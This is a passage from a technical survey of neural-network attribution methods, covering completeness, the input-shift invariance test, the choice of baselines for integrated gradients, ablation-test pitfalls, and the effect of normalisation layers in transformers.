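The strongest reply is that 2 is the right score for both A and B, because in each network income accounts for all of the difference between the outputs at the baseline and at the input. Ancona and colleagues consider contribution a more usual aim of an explanation than sensitivity. On this view, the theorem describes what goes wrong when people use a complete method to study local change, which the method isn't meant to measure.

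This defence works well when features don't interact. Each feature then has a definite contribution, and integrated gradients and SHAP both compute it. When features do interact, several attributions have the correct sum, and the defence doesn't establish which one is right. It also doesn't help the loan applicant, who probably cares more about what to change than about how the refusal came about.

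Completeness also gives the scores units, so each score in the flat-price model is an amount of money. A user can compare the scores of two flats, or add up the scores of all the pixels in one part of an image and report their share of the total. A user can't do either with a map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The share is only a way of dividing the total, though, and doesn't predict how the output would change if that part of the image were missing.

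If the attributions have the wrong sum, the discrepancy reveals numerical error in integrated gradients, or the size of the effective bias that gradient times input leaves out.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

A useful experiment would test completeness separately from the ranking of features. Researchers could take a complete method and create a second version by multiplying all the scores for each input by a random positive number, drawn separately for each input. Both versions would rank the features identically, but only the original scores would be on the output's scale. People or programs would then use each version's scores to predict how much specified changes to the input would alter the output. If both versions did equally well, completeness would add nothing for that task. The experiment should also include a method that uses the same computing time to run the network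 directly, since Bilodeau and colleagues argue that this can outperform more complex methods.

Researchers would also have to decide whether an explanation should describe the network or the data. Suppose x₁ measures a medical signal plus equipment noise, and x₂ measures only the noise. A network can recover the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, the input is (5, 3), and with a zero baseline the scores are 5 and −3. They sum to the output, 2, and describe the network correctly. But x₂ has no statistical association with the signal, so a doctor would be wrong to treat its score as evidence about the disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists integrated gradients, SHAP and relevance propagation among the methods that give them nonzero scores. An experiment that counted these scores as errors would penalize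 a method for describing the network accurately.

Even perfect experiments would not settle every disagreement between attributions. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), we know the output for every input, yet integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide it differently. Sarpong and Commey say that the question of which of two such attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. An experiment can show which division helps people with a particular task, but no further fact about the network would show that either division is the true one.

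## Should the map change when the input data are shifted?

Researchers can test an attribution method without knowing the correct scores by changing something that should not affect the map and checking whether the map stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, did this by adding a constant to the input data and adjusting the network's bias terms to cancel it.

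### How the test works

Each unit in the first layer computes w·x + b. If we add a fixed list of numbers m to every input, the unit's total rises by w·m, and subtracting w·m from the bias term brings it back:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All the later layers then receive the same signals as before. The second network's output and slopes at x + m therefore match the first network's at x. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should produce the same map for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

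They trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for the black background to 1 for the white pen stroke. For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. In another version, they added a chequered pattern to every image instead.

| Method | Constant subtracted from every pixel | Chequered pattern added |
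|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Map changes | Map changes |
| Relevance propagation | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Map changes |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |

Plain gradients also passed the first test, as did guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with whatever method it was averaging.

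Gradient times input fails because the pen strokes have the value 0 in the second network's input, so they all score zero and only the background can get a nonzero score.

The black baseline sets every pixel to the smallest value in the data. It passes the first test because that value falls from 0 to −1 along with the images. It fails the second because the baseline is uniform and can't match a chequered pattern, so the squares remain in the difference between input and baseline and appear in the map.

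PatternAttribution is a variant of relevance propagation that gets its reference point from the data. For each unit, it estimates the direction in which the inputs vary together with the unit's output. Adding a constant to all the data doesn't change how they vary, so by construction the map doesn't change either.

Passing isn't evidence of a good map, though. A method that gave every image the same scores would pass too.

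### The test on the small network

In the worked example, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 1, shifting the input by (1, 1) moves it from (3, 1) to (4, 2) and adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the hidden unit's total. The hidden bias term changes from −2 to −5 to cancel this increase.

| | Original network | Shifted network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, 2) | (4, 4) |
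| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1.8, 1.2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved with the data | (1.8, 1.2) | (1.8, 1.2) |
| Hidden bias term's share in full gradients | −2 | −5 |

On the path from (0, 0) to (4, 2), the hidden unit's total is 8α − 5, so the unit is on for the last 37.5% of the path. The average slopes are (0.375, 0.75), and multiplying them by the distances 4 and 2 gives (1.5, 1.5). If the baseline moves to (1, 1), the total becomes 5α − 2, the same as in the original network.

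Both sets of integrated gradients sum to 3, so checking completeness wouldn't reveal the change. Full gradients still sum to the output, since 4 + 4 − 5 + 1 = 4, but the features now get 3 more and the hidden bias term 3 less. The amount of an output attributed to the bias terms therefore depends partly on where the data's scale starts.

If no slope is zero, someone can even choose a shift that makes gradient times input produce any scores they like. For example, dividing the desired scores (0, 10) by the slopes (1, 2) gives the input (0, 5). A shift of (−3, 4) produces that input, and changing the hidden bias term to −7 keeps the output at 4.

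Kindermans and colleagues used this procedure to make the explanation of a digit look like a hand-drawn cat. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline, but not in the map from PatternAttribution.

### Is the method unreliable, or did the question change?

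Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the methods that failed are unreliable. The shift doesn't affect any prediction, so a map that responds to it shows something that played no part in the prediction. They also see a risk of deliberate deception. A person would notice a cat in an image, but might not notice a similar manipulation of audio or text data.

The alternative reading is that the baseline helps define what an attribution explains, so it has to move with the data. The two networks agree only on matching inputs, and a zero input to the second network matches the input −m in the first. In the worked example, integrated gradients from zero compare (3, 1) with (0, 0) in the original network but with the equivalent of (−1, −1) in the shifted one, so the attributions can differ.

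Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each degree Celsius, and the temperature is 20 °C. With a baseline of 0 °C, temperature gets a score of 40. In Fahrenheit, the input is 68 and the matching baseline is 32, so the score is still 40. If a user leaves the baseline at zero after switching to Fahrenheit, the score rises to about 76, because 0 °F is about −18 °C.

This is the affine scale invariance axiom from the section on integrated gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi define it for a change to the input, the baseline and the function together, and note that the Shapley value with a single baseline satisfies it too. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) used the axiom six years before the shift test.

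Shifting the input and the baseline by the same m leaves their difference unchanged, and the shifted network has the same gradients along the shifted path as the original network had along the original path. The attribution map therefore stays the same for any m, including a chequered pattern or an image of a cat.

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* argues that the shift test was unfair because it let the black baseline move with the data but held the zero baseline still. When the zero baseline moved by the same amount as the data, a uniform shift of 0.5 left the map unchanged. However, the paper reports that moving the baseline did not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift.

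That second result can't be right if the bias terms cancelled the shift exactly and the baseline moved by the same cross, because the proof covers this case. The paper explains the result with curves of the network's uncertainty on uniform images, whose pixels all have the same value. A baseline with a cross on it isn't uniform, so the curves don't describe the path from that baseline to the input.

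*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives an example with a different kind of model that predicts house prices in New Taipei City, using the average house as the baseline. Rescaling and shifting the features changed the input values considerably but left the attributions identical. According to the paper, normalising the data before training can still change the attributions, because training may then produce a different model.

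For integrated gradients, the second reading is more convincing. The test exposes a baseline that the user hasn't fully specified, and shifting the baseline with the data solves the problem. The same applies to SHAP, which passes automatically if the background dataset comes from the shifted data.

The criticism of gradient times input and the epsilon rule is harder to answer, because a baseline of zero is built into their formulas. A user can multiply the slopes by x − x′ instead of x, but that means choosing a baseline, which these methods were supposed to avoid.

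Integrated gradients is complete and gives the same map after the shift if its baseline is shifted with the data. A method can therefore pass this test without giving up completeness, even though Srinivas and Fleuret describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence, a property that conflicts with completeness.

### What zero means after normalisation

Shifts like these are routine, because most image software normalises pixel values before they reach the network. A common method subtracts each colour channel's average over ImageNet and divides by that channel's standard deviation. A tutorial on explaining models from PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, calls this "standard ImageNet normalization".

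After this step, a pixel of zeros has the average colour of ImageNet. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.485 red, 0.456 green and 0.406 blue, a slightly brownish grey. Black becomes roughly (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80).

The documentation of Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, shows how easily this causes confusion. According to Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the software uses a baseline of zero if the user doesn't supply one. In Captum's *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models*, the code normalises a photograph in the standard way and computes integrated gradients without supplying a baseline. The text says the path starts at "the black image", but a later example that covers parts of the same photograph correctly describes the value 0 as "a gray patch".

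The mix-up matters because the parts of a photograph that match the baseline score zero. With Captum's default baseline, the parts that are the average grey score zero, not the black parts.

Other software uses other input conventions. TensorFlow's integrated gradients tutorial uses a network that takes pixel values from 0 to 1, so the all-zero baseline is a black image. Keras' *ResNet models* describes two conventions for closely related networks in the same library.

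| Source and network | Pixel values the network receives | Colour of an all-zero image |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, Inception V1 | 0 to 1 | Black |
| Captum, ResNet-18 | Average subtracted, then divided by the standard deviation | Average colour of ImageNet |
| Keras, ResNet50 | Average subtracted | Average colour of ImageNet |
| Keras, ResNet50V2 | −1 to 1 | Mid-grey |
| *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, digits | −0.42 to 2.82 | Dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white |
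| Kindermans and colleagues, second digit network | −1 to 0 | White |

Two papers that both report a "zero baseline" may therefore have used different images, and their maps aren't directly comparable. Describing the baseline in the original units, such as "black, before normalisation", would avoid the ambiguity. To use that baseline, the user has to normalise the black image in the same way as the input.

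Subtracting the average protects against the shift test, because adding a constant to all the data raises the average by the same constant and leaves the normalised values unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation would have protected many of the methods they tested, but they don't consider it a systematic solution because it wouldn't counter every transformation.

Normalisation can also happen either before the network or inside it. Some models normalise their input in the first layer, where subtracting the average acts as an implicit bias term. Gradient times input then multiplies each gradient by the raw pixel value. If the same step came before the network, the method would multiply by the normalised value instead, so the scores would differ even though the photograph and the prediction are the same. Integrated gradients gives the same scores in both cases, provided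 that the baseline is the same picture.

A network without bias terms cannot compensate for a shift in its input data. If the data are shifted by (1, 1), ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) needs a bias of −3 inside the ReLU to produce the same outputs as before. The way the data are prepared for such a network therefore also determines what its fixed baseline of zero represents.

### Shifts in time

A shift can also mean that the same signal starts earlier or later. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) studies this kind of shift in recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The network stays the same, and nothing is added to the measured values.

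They use integrated gradients with a recording of the person at rest as the baseline. They argue that a baseline of zeros would make little sense, because no heart produces such a signal and cardiologists judge changes against a resting recording. But a recording can start at any point in the heartbeat. If the spike of one heartbeat lines up with a flat stretch of the baseline, the difference between them is large for reasons unrelated to the heart's condition.

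Their method shifts the resting recording by up to one heartbeat, moving any samples that fall off one end to the other end. At each position, it multiplies the two recordings sample by sample and adds up the products. The baseline is the resting recording at the position with the largest total, ignoring sign.

Getnet and colleagues recorded 54 people during seven activities, from sitting to running, and used a network that recognised the activity with 98.5% accuracy. They divided each heartbeat into four equal parts and added up the scores in each. The two middle parts almost always scored higher than the outer two. The middle parts roughly contain the T wave, which appears as the heart's main chambers recover from a beat, and the P wave, which comes just before the next beat. The outer parts contain the tall spike called the QRS complex.

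Their explanation is that exercise changes the P and T waves more than the QRS complex. That is plausible, but the alignment may contribute to the result. The tall spikes strongly influence the sum of products, so the method tends to select a baseline whose spikes line up with those of the input. The input and baseline then differ little at the spikes, which lowers the spikes' scores whatever the network does there. A comparison with unaligned baselines would help separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't include one. A single shift also can't align every beat when the heart beats faster than it did at rest.

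A map should respond differently to the two kinds of shift. When someone adds a constant to every pixel and the bias terms cancel it, each pixel should keep its score. When a recording starts a fifth of a second later, the T wave appears a fifth of a second earlier in the recording, and the wave's score should move with it. Passing one of these tests is not evidence that a method would pass the other.

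## Zero, mean and background baselines compared

In the worked example, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 1 at (3, 1), integrated gradients can give x₂ a positive, negative or zero score. Only the baseline differs between the rows of this table.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Mean input, (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
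| Average over (0, 0) and (2, 2) | 1 and 5, average 3 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1 |

The three scores of x₂ differ because each measures its contribution relative to a different baseline. With the zero baseline, x₂ scores 1.2, the amount it added to the output as both features rose together from zero. With the mean baseline, it scores 0 because x₂ is 1 in both this input and the mean input. With the background baseline, it scores −0.4, its contribution to the difference between this input's output, 4, and the average output of the two references, 3.

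The hidden bias term makes the last two rows differ, even though (1, 1) is the mean of (0, 0) and (2, 2). Without it, x₂ would score 2 relative to (0, 0) and −2 relative to (2, 2), which averages to 0. The bias term lowers the first score to 1.2 but leaves the second at −2.

### Features that match their baseline

Integrated gradients assigns a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline, however steeply the output changes with that feature. A reader could therefore conclude from the second row of the table that the network ignores x₂, although raising x₂ by 1 would raise the output by 2.

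Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give a medical example. Suppose a network has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, that reading gets zero attribution in the explanation of the patient's high risk. Explanations for healthy patients are also strange, because the method compares their normal readings with a fatal one.

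In a photograph that a classifier correctly labelled "killer whale", the attribution map from a black baseline left out the black parts of the whale. Using another colour would only change which parts are left out. A white baseline, for example, would give zero attribution to the whale's white patches.

The zero scores are defensible if black stands for the absence of a feature, because absent features should get no credit. Sturmfels and colleagues accept that this is central to what a baseline means. The defence works for a white digit on a black background but not for the whale, where black is part of the animal.

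A feature that matches its reference value scores zero. Averaging over many references reduces this problem, because a pixel rarely matches all of them. But in a linear model, a feature at its background mean still scores zero, since the references above it cancel those below it. For example, a patient with average blood pressure gets a score of zero for it against a background of typical patients, which is correct if the question is what makes this patient unusual.

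### How the maps change with the baseline

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on four ImageNet photographs with an Inception V4 classifier. Their maps show the absolute value of each pixel's score, summed over the three colour channels, so a change of sign like the one in the worked example would not show. Sarpong and Commey cite the study as evidence that zero and mean baselines disagree on the sign of most features, but it does not compare the signs that the two baselines give.

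Besides plain colours, the study tried five kinds of baseline:

- The maximum distance baseline sets every colour value to whichever end of its range is further from the actual value. No pixel can match it. But the result is a crude negative of the photograph, so it carries a lot of information about the image and hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy of the photograph removes detail in a way that people find natural. A pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred, so the map favours edges and fine texture over the smooth interior of an object.
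- Uniform noise gives every pixel a random colour. Some pixels match their random reference by chance and drop out of the map, which leaves speckles unless the user averages over many draws.
- Gaussian noise starts from the photograph and adds a random amount to each pixel. As the noise gets stronger, clipping to the valid range makes this baseline approach uniform noise.
- Photographs from the training data serve as references in expected gradients, so the comparison is with other real images.

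The training data, Gaussian noise and blur baselines all gave maps that looked reasonable. Sturmfels and colleagues relate the Gaussian baseline to SmoothGrad, which also averages over noisy copies of the image. One common form of SmoothGrad multiplies the slopes by the noisy image, while the Gaussian baseline multiplies them by the noise alone. SmoothGrad also takes the slopes only at the noisy image, while the Gaussian baseline takes them along the path between the noisy image and the original. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that both methods produce smooth maps because independent noise breaks up the correlation between neighbouring pixels, so the network can't rely on a single pixel from each group.

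Maps of absolute values can hide a problem with the Gaussian baseline. Apart from clipping, each pixel is as likely to lie above its reference as below it. In a linear model, the positive and negative scores therefore cancel, and every pixel's true average is zero. The same holds in the worked example if the noise is too weak to turn off the hidden unit. A finite number of draws leaves a random remainder whose typical size is proportional to the slope, so the map can outline an object even when nearly all of the picture is sampling error.

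### Measurements on photographs

To compare the baselines numerically, Sturmfels and colleagues ran ablation tests on 1,000 correctly classified photographs. They replaced a growing share of the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the correct class's score fell. One version of the test replaced the pixels with a mean value, and the other used a blurred copy of the photograph.

The training-data and uniform-noise baselines beat most of the others in these tests. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones. A second kind of test replaced a whole box around the centre of mass of each attribution map, so that neighbouring pixels wouldn't reveal what was missing. All the baselines did about the same on this test, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. A random map's centre of mass falls near the middle of the image, where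 photographers usually put the subject, so its box often covers the subject too.

Sturmfels and colleagues gave every baseline 500 samples. Baselines drawn from a distribution need more samples than a fixed image does, so this budget disadvantaged the training data and uniform noise baselines, which makes their good results more convincing. The researchers still declined to name a best baseline.

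In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how the baseline affects integrated gradients, guided integrated gradients and their own method, spectral integrated gradients. They used a ResNet-18 classifier and 500 ImageNet photographs. Spectral integrated gradients changes the path that integrated gradients takes from the baseline to the image. It splits the difference between the two into simple patterns and adds them from largest to smallest, so broad shapes appear before fine detail.

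They scored the maps with DiffID, a measure introduced by Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*. DiffID is the insertion test result minus the deletion test result, and a higher value is better. If altered images merely confuse the network, this distorts both results, and the subtraction should cancel part of the distortion.

| Method | Zero | Mean | Blur | Highest minus lowest |
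|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, switching from zero to blur nearly doubled the result. But blur was best only for the first method, while the mean was best for the second and zero for the third, so a recommendation that holds for one path may be wrong for another. Sarpong and Commey advise against zero baselines for images and prefer a blurred or mean image, which fits the first two rows of the table but not the third.

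In the table, the spectral method leads integrated gradients by 0.189 from a zero baseline but by only 0.010 from a blurred one. Most of its apparent advantage in this test comes from working better with a baseline that suits integrated gradients badly. Kim and colleagues present the narrow range as a strength of their method, which is fair, but a user who can choose the baseline gains much less from the new path.

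The zero baseline Kim and colleagues used may not have been the black image they describe. Their code sets every input value to zero, but they don't say whether they normalised the photographs first. If they did, zero would be the average colour of ImageNet. The mean baseline gave different results, so it would then have to be something else, such as the average colour of each photograph.

### Measurements outside photography

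Tables of measurements have no obvious equivalent of a black image. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that separates simulated particle collisions containing a hypothetical heavy quark from ten kinds of ordinary collision. Its inputs are quantities such as momenta, masses and angles. Some of these quantities can never be zero, so an input of all zeros does not describe a physical collision. An angle can be zero, but that is a specific direction rather than a missing value.

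Bardhan and colleagues compared the zero baseline with an average over 200 ordinary collisions, about 20 of each kind. A second version of the average weighted each kind by how often it occurs. They averaged the scores over 5,000 heavy-quark collisions to rank the features, then trained new networks on only the top few features of each ranking.

With fewer than about 15 features, both averaged baselines gave more accurate networks than the zero baseline. Accuracy levelled off at about 12 features. The weighted average did slightly better than the unweighted one. All three rankings put the total momentum across the beam first. But the zero baseline's top five left out a lepton's momentum and the missing energy, both of which physicists expect to be high in heavy-quark collisions.

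The retraining result is good evidence that ordinary collisions make a better baseline for choosing features, but weaker evidence that the zero baseline misdescribed the original network. The retraining test measures how well features separate heavy-quark collisions from ordinary ones, and attributions computed against a baseline of ordinary collisions measure nearly the same thing. Bardhan and colleagues also tried an ablation test but found no clear pattern, probably because many features carried overlapping information.

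Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained networks to tell 70 people with major depression from 70 healthy people, using EEG recordings from 19 electrodes. They computed integrated gradients with two baselines, and the ranking of the electrodes stayed largely the same, which suggests that the choice of baseline hardly matters.

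The result is weaker evidence than it appears. The paper describes the second baseline in one place as random noise with the mean and variance of the training data, and in another as a baseline specific to each person. If it was noise, both baselines were centred on zero, because Šarčević and Frid had normalised each electrode's signal to a mean of zero. They also averaged the absolute scores over time, recordings and people before ranking the electrodes, which can hide large differences between individual maps.

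In the same study, DeepSHAP with 40 background recordings gave a noticeably different ranking. Its rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.36 and 0.44, while the correlation between integrated gradients and permutation importance was 0.89. The use of background recordings may not explain this difference, because permutation importance also fills in signals from other recordings, by shuffling one electrode's signals between them. Since the method and the baseline changed together, the difference could come from either one or both.

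Mamalakis and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2023 about a network that predicts global mean temperature from a map of local temperatures. In their review, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe how the explanation of one year's prediction changed with the baseline:

| Baseline | Question | What the map showed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | Broad areas of the tropics and subtropics |
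| Average of 1850–1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period? | Land and mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | Why was 2022 about 0.3 °C cooler than 2025? | Small scores |

Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical results when they used the same baseline, so in that study the baseline mattered much more than the method. The network was probably close to linear, because the task is close to averaging a map. In a nearly linear network, each score is roughly a slope multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, so the baseline is the main choice that can change the scores.

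### A system with known equations

Higgs and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could calculate what the maps should show. They trained a network to predict the Lorenz-63 system, a simple, chaotic model of convection with three equations. The network predicted it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.9999. Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could compute the true slopes without the network. They put these slopes into the formulas for three kinds of explanation: plain gradients, gradient times input (which has zero as its built-in baseline) and integrated gradients from the system's mean state.

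They compared these reference scores with the methods' scores for the network at 500 states of the system. For the two kinds of method that have a baseline, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for one rule of relevance propagation. The correlation with the reference for the other kind was only 0.19 to 0.33.

Two maps of the same prediction can therefore disagree strongly even when both are nearly correct, because they measure different things. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, since integrated gradients also averages slopes along a path and gradient times input doesn't. But it weakens the common argument that when two methods disagree, at least one must have failed.

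### References chosen near the input

Yang and colleagues object to using either zero or the full training set as the baseline. In their example, the zero baseline gives too little weight to dark pixels, and the training set gives too much to the irrelevant background. They propose using training images that the network scores similarly to the input.

Yang and colleagues' method, local path integration, runs the network on the training images and groups them by their class scores. It then divides each group into smaller clusters and takes the images closest to the cluster centres as references. To explain an input, it averages integrated gradients over references from the input's group. They report that it consistently beat earlier path methods on ImageNet with two classifiers.

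The motivation is weak dependence, the requirement that an explanation stay the same within one linear region. If the reference lies in the same region as the input, each score is the slope times the distance from the reference.

The distance between the input and the reference still matters. Suppose the slopes in a region are 3 and 1, and the input is (4, 4). The reference (3.9, 3.9) gives scores of 0.3 and 0.1, in the same proportion as the slopes, but the reference (3.9, 3.6) gives 0.3 and 0.4, which reverses the order. For weak dependence, the reference must therefore be in the same region as the input and differ from it by the same amount in every feature.

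Two photographs with similar class scores also may not lie in the same region, and they usually differ in thousands of pixels. Yang and colleagues rely on such differences, since they want some references to be far enough from the input to represent missing features. The method therefore needs references both near the input and far from it. Because the references have similar class scores, the difference in output that the method divides among the pixels also tends to be small. The method explains what distinguishes an image from others to which the network gives similar scores, which may not be what someone means by asking why the network classified an image as a dog.

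### A matching test favours the matching baseline

An ablation test must replace the features it removes with other values, and choosing those values is the same problem as choosing a baseline. In the worked example, integrated gradients give (1.8, 1.2) from the baseline (0, 0), ranking x₁ first, and (1, 2) from (2, 0), ranking x₂ first. An ablation test could replace the top-ranked feature and measure how far the output drops from 4.

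| Map | Drop when the test fills in values from (0, 0) | Drop when it fills in values from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0), removes x₁ | 3 | 1 |
| Baseline (2, 0), removes x₂ | 2 | 2 |

Each attribution map does best on the test that uses its own baseline. This is because the map's scores divide up the effect of moving all the features to their baseline values, and the test measures the effect of moving some of them there.

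This makes some of the results on photographs hard to interpret. In the test by Sturmfels and colleagues, the blurred baseline did best when the test also used blur, which is weak evidence for blur in general. Kim and colleagues don't say what replaced the missing pixels in their comparison of baselines, so we can't tell which column of their table had an advantage. DiffID doesn't remove the problem, because the insertion and deletion tests both need a replacement value.

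The results for training data and uniform noise baselines are better evidence, since no test used either as the filler. They are still not completely independent of the filler, because the average of many random colours or photographs is a middling colour, probably close to the mean value that one version of the test filled in.

A fairer experiment would pair every baseline with every filler and give most weight to results where the two differ. Sturmfels and colleagues raised part of this, asking whether a uniform noise baseline would do better if the test also filled in uniform noise, but left it to future work.

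Replacing pixels also produces images unlike any in the network's training data. The score may then fall because the replaced pixels were important, or only because the image is unfamiliar. The path used by integrated gradients also passes through unfamiliar images, so this objection to ablation tests applies to its attribution maps too.

Retraining the network on the damaged images avoids testing it on a kind of image it wasn't trained on, but can give an accurate map a low score. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first, a new network trained without the first can use the second and stay accurate. A map that correctly highlighted the first feature then appears to have highlighted an unimportant one.

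### Maps that only look right

The numerical tests are hard to interpret, but choosing the baseline whose maps best outline the object can fail too. Sturmfels and colleagues showed this by altering a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner indicated the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that it relied heavily on the patch.

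Expected gradients, with the training data as references, highlighted the corner. An edge detector followed by smoothing highlighted the digit, as most people would expect a good explanation to do, even though it doesn't use the network and would produce the same map for any network.

The example also shows the weakness of a black baseline. The patch is black for the digit 0, so integrated gradients from a black image must give it a score of zero, even though the network relies on its blackness to recognize the 0. Baselines with brighter patches avoid this.

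Sturmfels and colleagues deliberately built a second set of altered digits on which a popular automatic check gives the wrong result. The check replaces a network's weights with random numbers and rejects an attribution method if its maps don't change. Each image contained scattered noise whose brightness encoded the correct answer. The maps of an accurate network then looked like those of an untrained one, so expected gradients would have failed the check even though the accurate network did use the noise. The researchers recommend running such checks on ordinary data.

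Asking more people which map looks better doesn't solve the problem, because people know where the dog is in a photograph but not what the network used to recognise it. A more useful study would give people a task, such as finding the corner patch or predicting the network's next mistake, and compare how well they do using maps from different baselines. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations with domain experts doing real work remain rare, even though they are often the most relevant to decisions.

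### What a study should report

Sarpong and Commey argue that a result's dependence on the baseline is a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the scores as the one true explanation. Otherwise, the scores should differ because the questions differ. To make the question explicit, they propose a ten-item checklist, which is not an agreed standard. The right-hand column of the table follows their illustration for integrated gradients on an image classifier.

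| What to report | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | ResNet-50, raw score of the predicted class |
| What counts as a feature, and how the map displays the scores | Single pixels |
| The baseline or background dataset | A copy blurred with a width of 30 pixels |
| What replaces an absent feature | The value from the single reference |
| The path or sampling scheme | A straight line with 200 steps |
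| Which axioms hold | Completeness, linearity, symmetry and others |
| Approximation error and randomness | Under 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
| A check that the map depends on the trained network | Passed when random weights replaced the trained ones |
| A measure of accuracy and one of stability | Insertion score of 0.74; maximum sensitivity of 0.18 |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Saturation; unrealistic images along the path |

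Explaining the raw class score instead of the probability lowered DiffID for Kim and colleagues' method by an average of 0.129 across nine combinations of dataset and network. That drop is nearly as large as the whole effect of the baseline on integrated gradients.

The checklist also helps with disagreements between methods. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and measuring the approximation error in each. The methods really disagree only if all of these match. By this standard, the low agreement between DeepSHAP and integrated gradients on the brain recordings does not yet show that the methods disagree, because they used different baselines.

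The evidence on baselines suggests reporting two things besides a description of the baseline in the data's original units. The first is what an ablation test put in place of the missing features. The illustration includes an insertion score of 0.74 but not the input the test started from. If that input was a blurred copy, the test used the same baseline as the map. The second is the output at the baseline, or the average output over the background, placed next to the output being explained. In the worked example, readers could then see whether the scores divide up a difference of 3, 2 or 1.

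## Transformers and language models

A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, takes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a stack of layers then adds to these lists. In an attention layer, each position gathers information from other positions. The layer computes a score for each of those positions, turns the scores into weights that sum to one (a softmax), and takes the weighted sum of vectors called values. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, often multiplying two signals so that one acts as a gate for the other. Before most of these steps, a normalisation layer divides the list by a measure of its size or spread. At the end, a language model computes a logit for every token that could come next. A token's attribution is usually the sum of the attribution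 scores for the numbers in its embedding.

Golden (2025) points out in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* that many open-weight language models have no bias terms in their linear layers. In a ReLU network without biases, gradient-times-input attributions add up to the output. But the proof requires that doubling the input doubles the output, and normalisation, gating and attention all break that condition.

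### Why the scores stop adding up

The final normalisation layer is the simplest case. Let h be the last hidden vector and z(h) a logit. Normalisation divides h by its own size, so for any positive k

z(kh) = z(h)

Differentiate both sides with respect to k and set k to 1. The right side doesn't depend on k, so

Σ hᵢ · ∂z/∂hᵢ = 0

Gradient times activation therefore sums to zero at this point, whatever the logit is.

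Suppose h is (3, 4) and the logit weights the normalised vector by (2, 1). To keep the numbers simple, we normalise by dividing by the length of h, which is 5. Language models often divide by the root mean square instead, which differs only by a constant factor. The normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8), so the logit is 2. The slopes of the logit with respect to h are (0.16, −0.12), and multiplying them by h gives scores of 0.48 and −0.48, which sum to 0 rather than to the logit of 2.

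In practice the sum is only close to zero, because the layer adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Ali and colleagues that an implicit constant absorbs a fraction of the relevance equal to variance / (variance + ε). With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, that fraction is more than 99.99%.

The last hidden vector is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added to it, so the direct contributions of these parts to the logit also sum to zero. The total at the embeddings need not be zero, because scaling an embedding changes its weight relative to what the layers add later.

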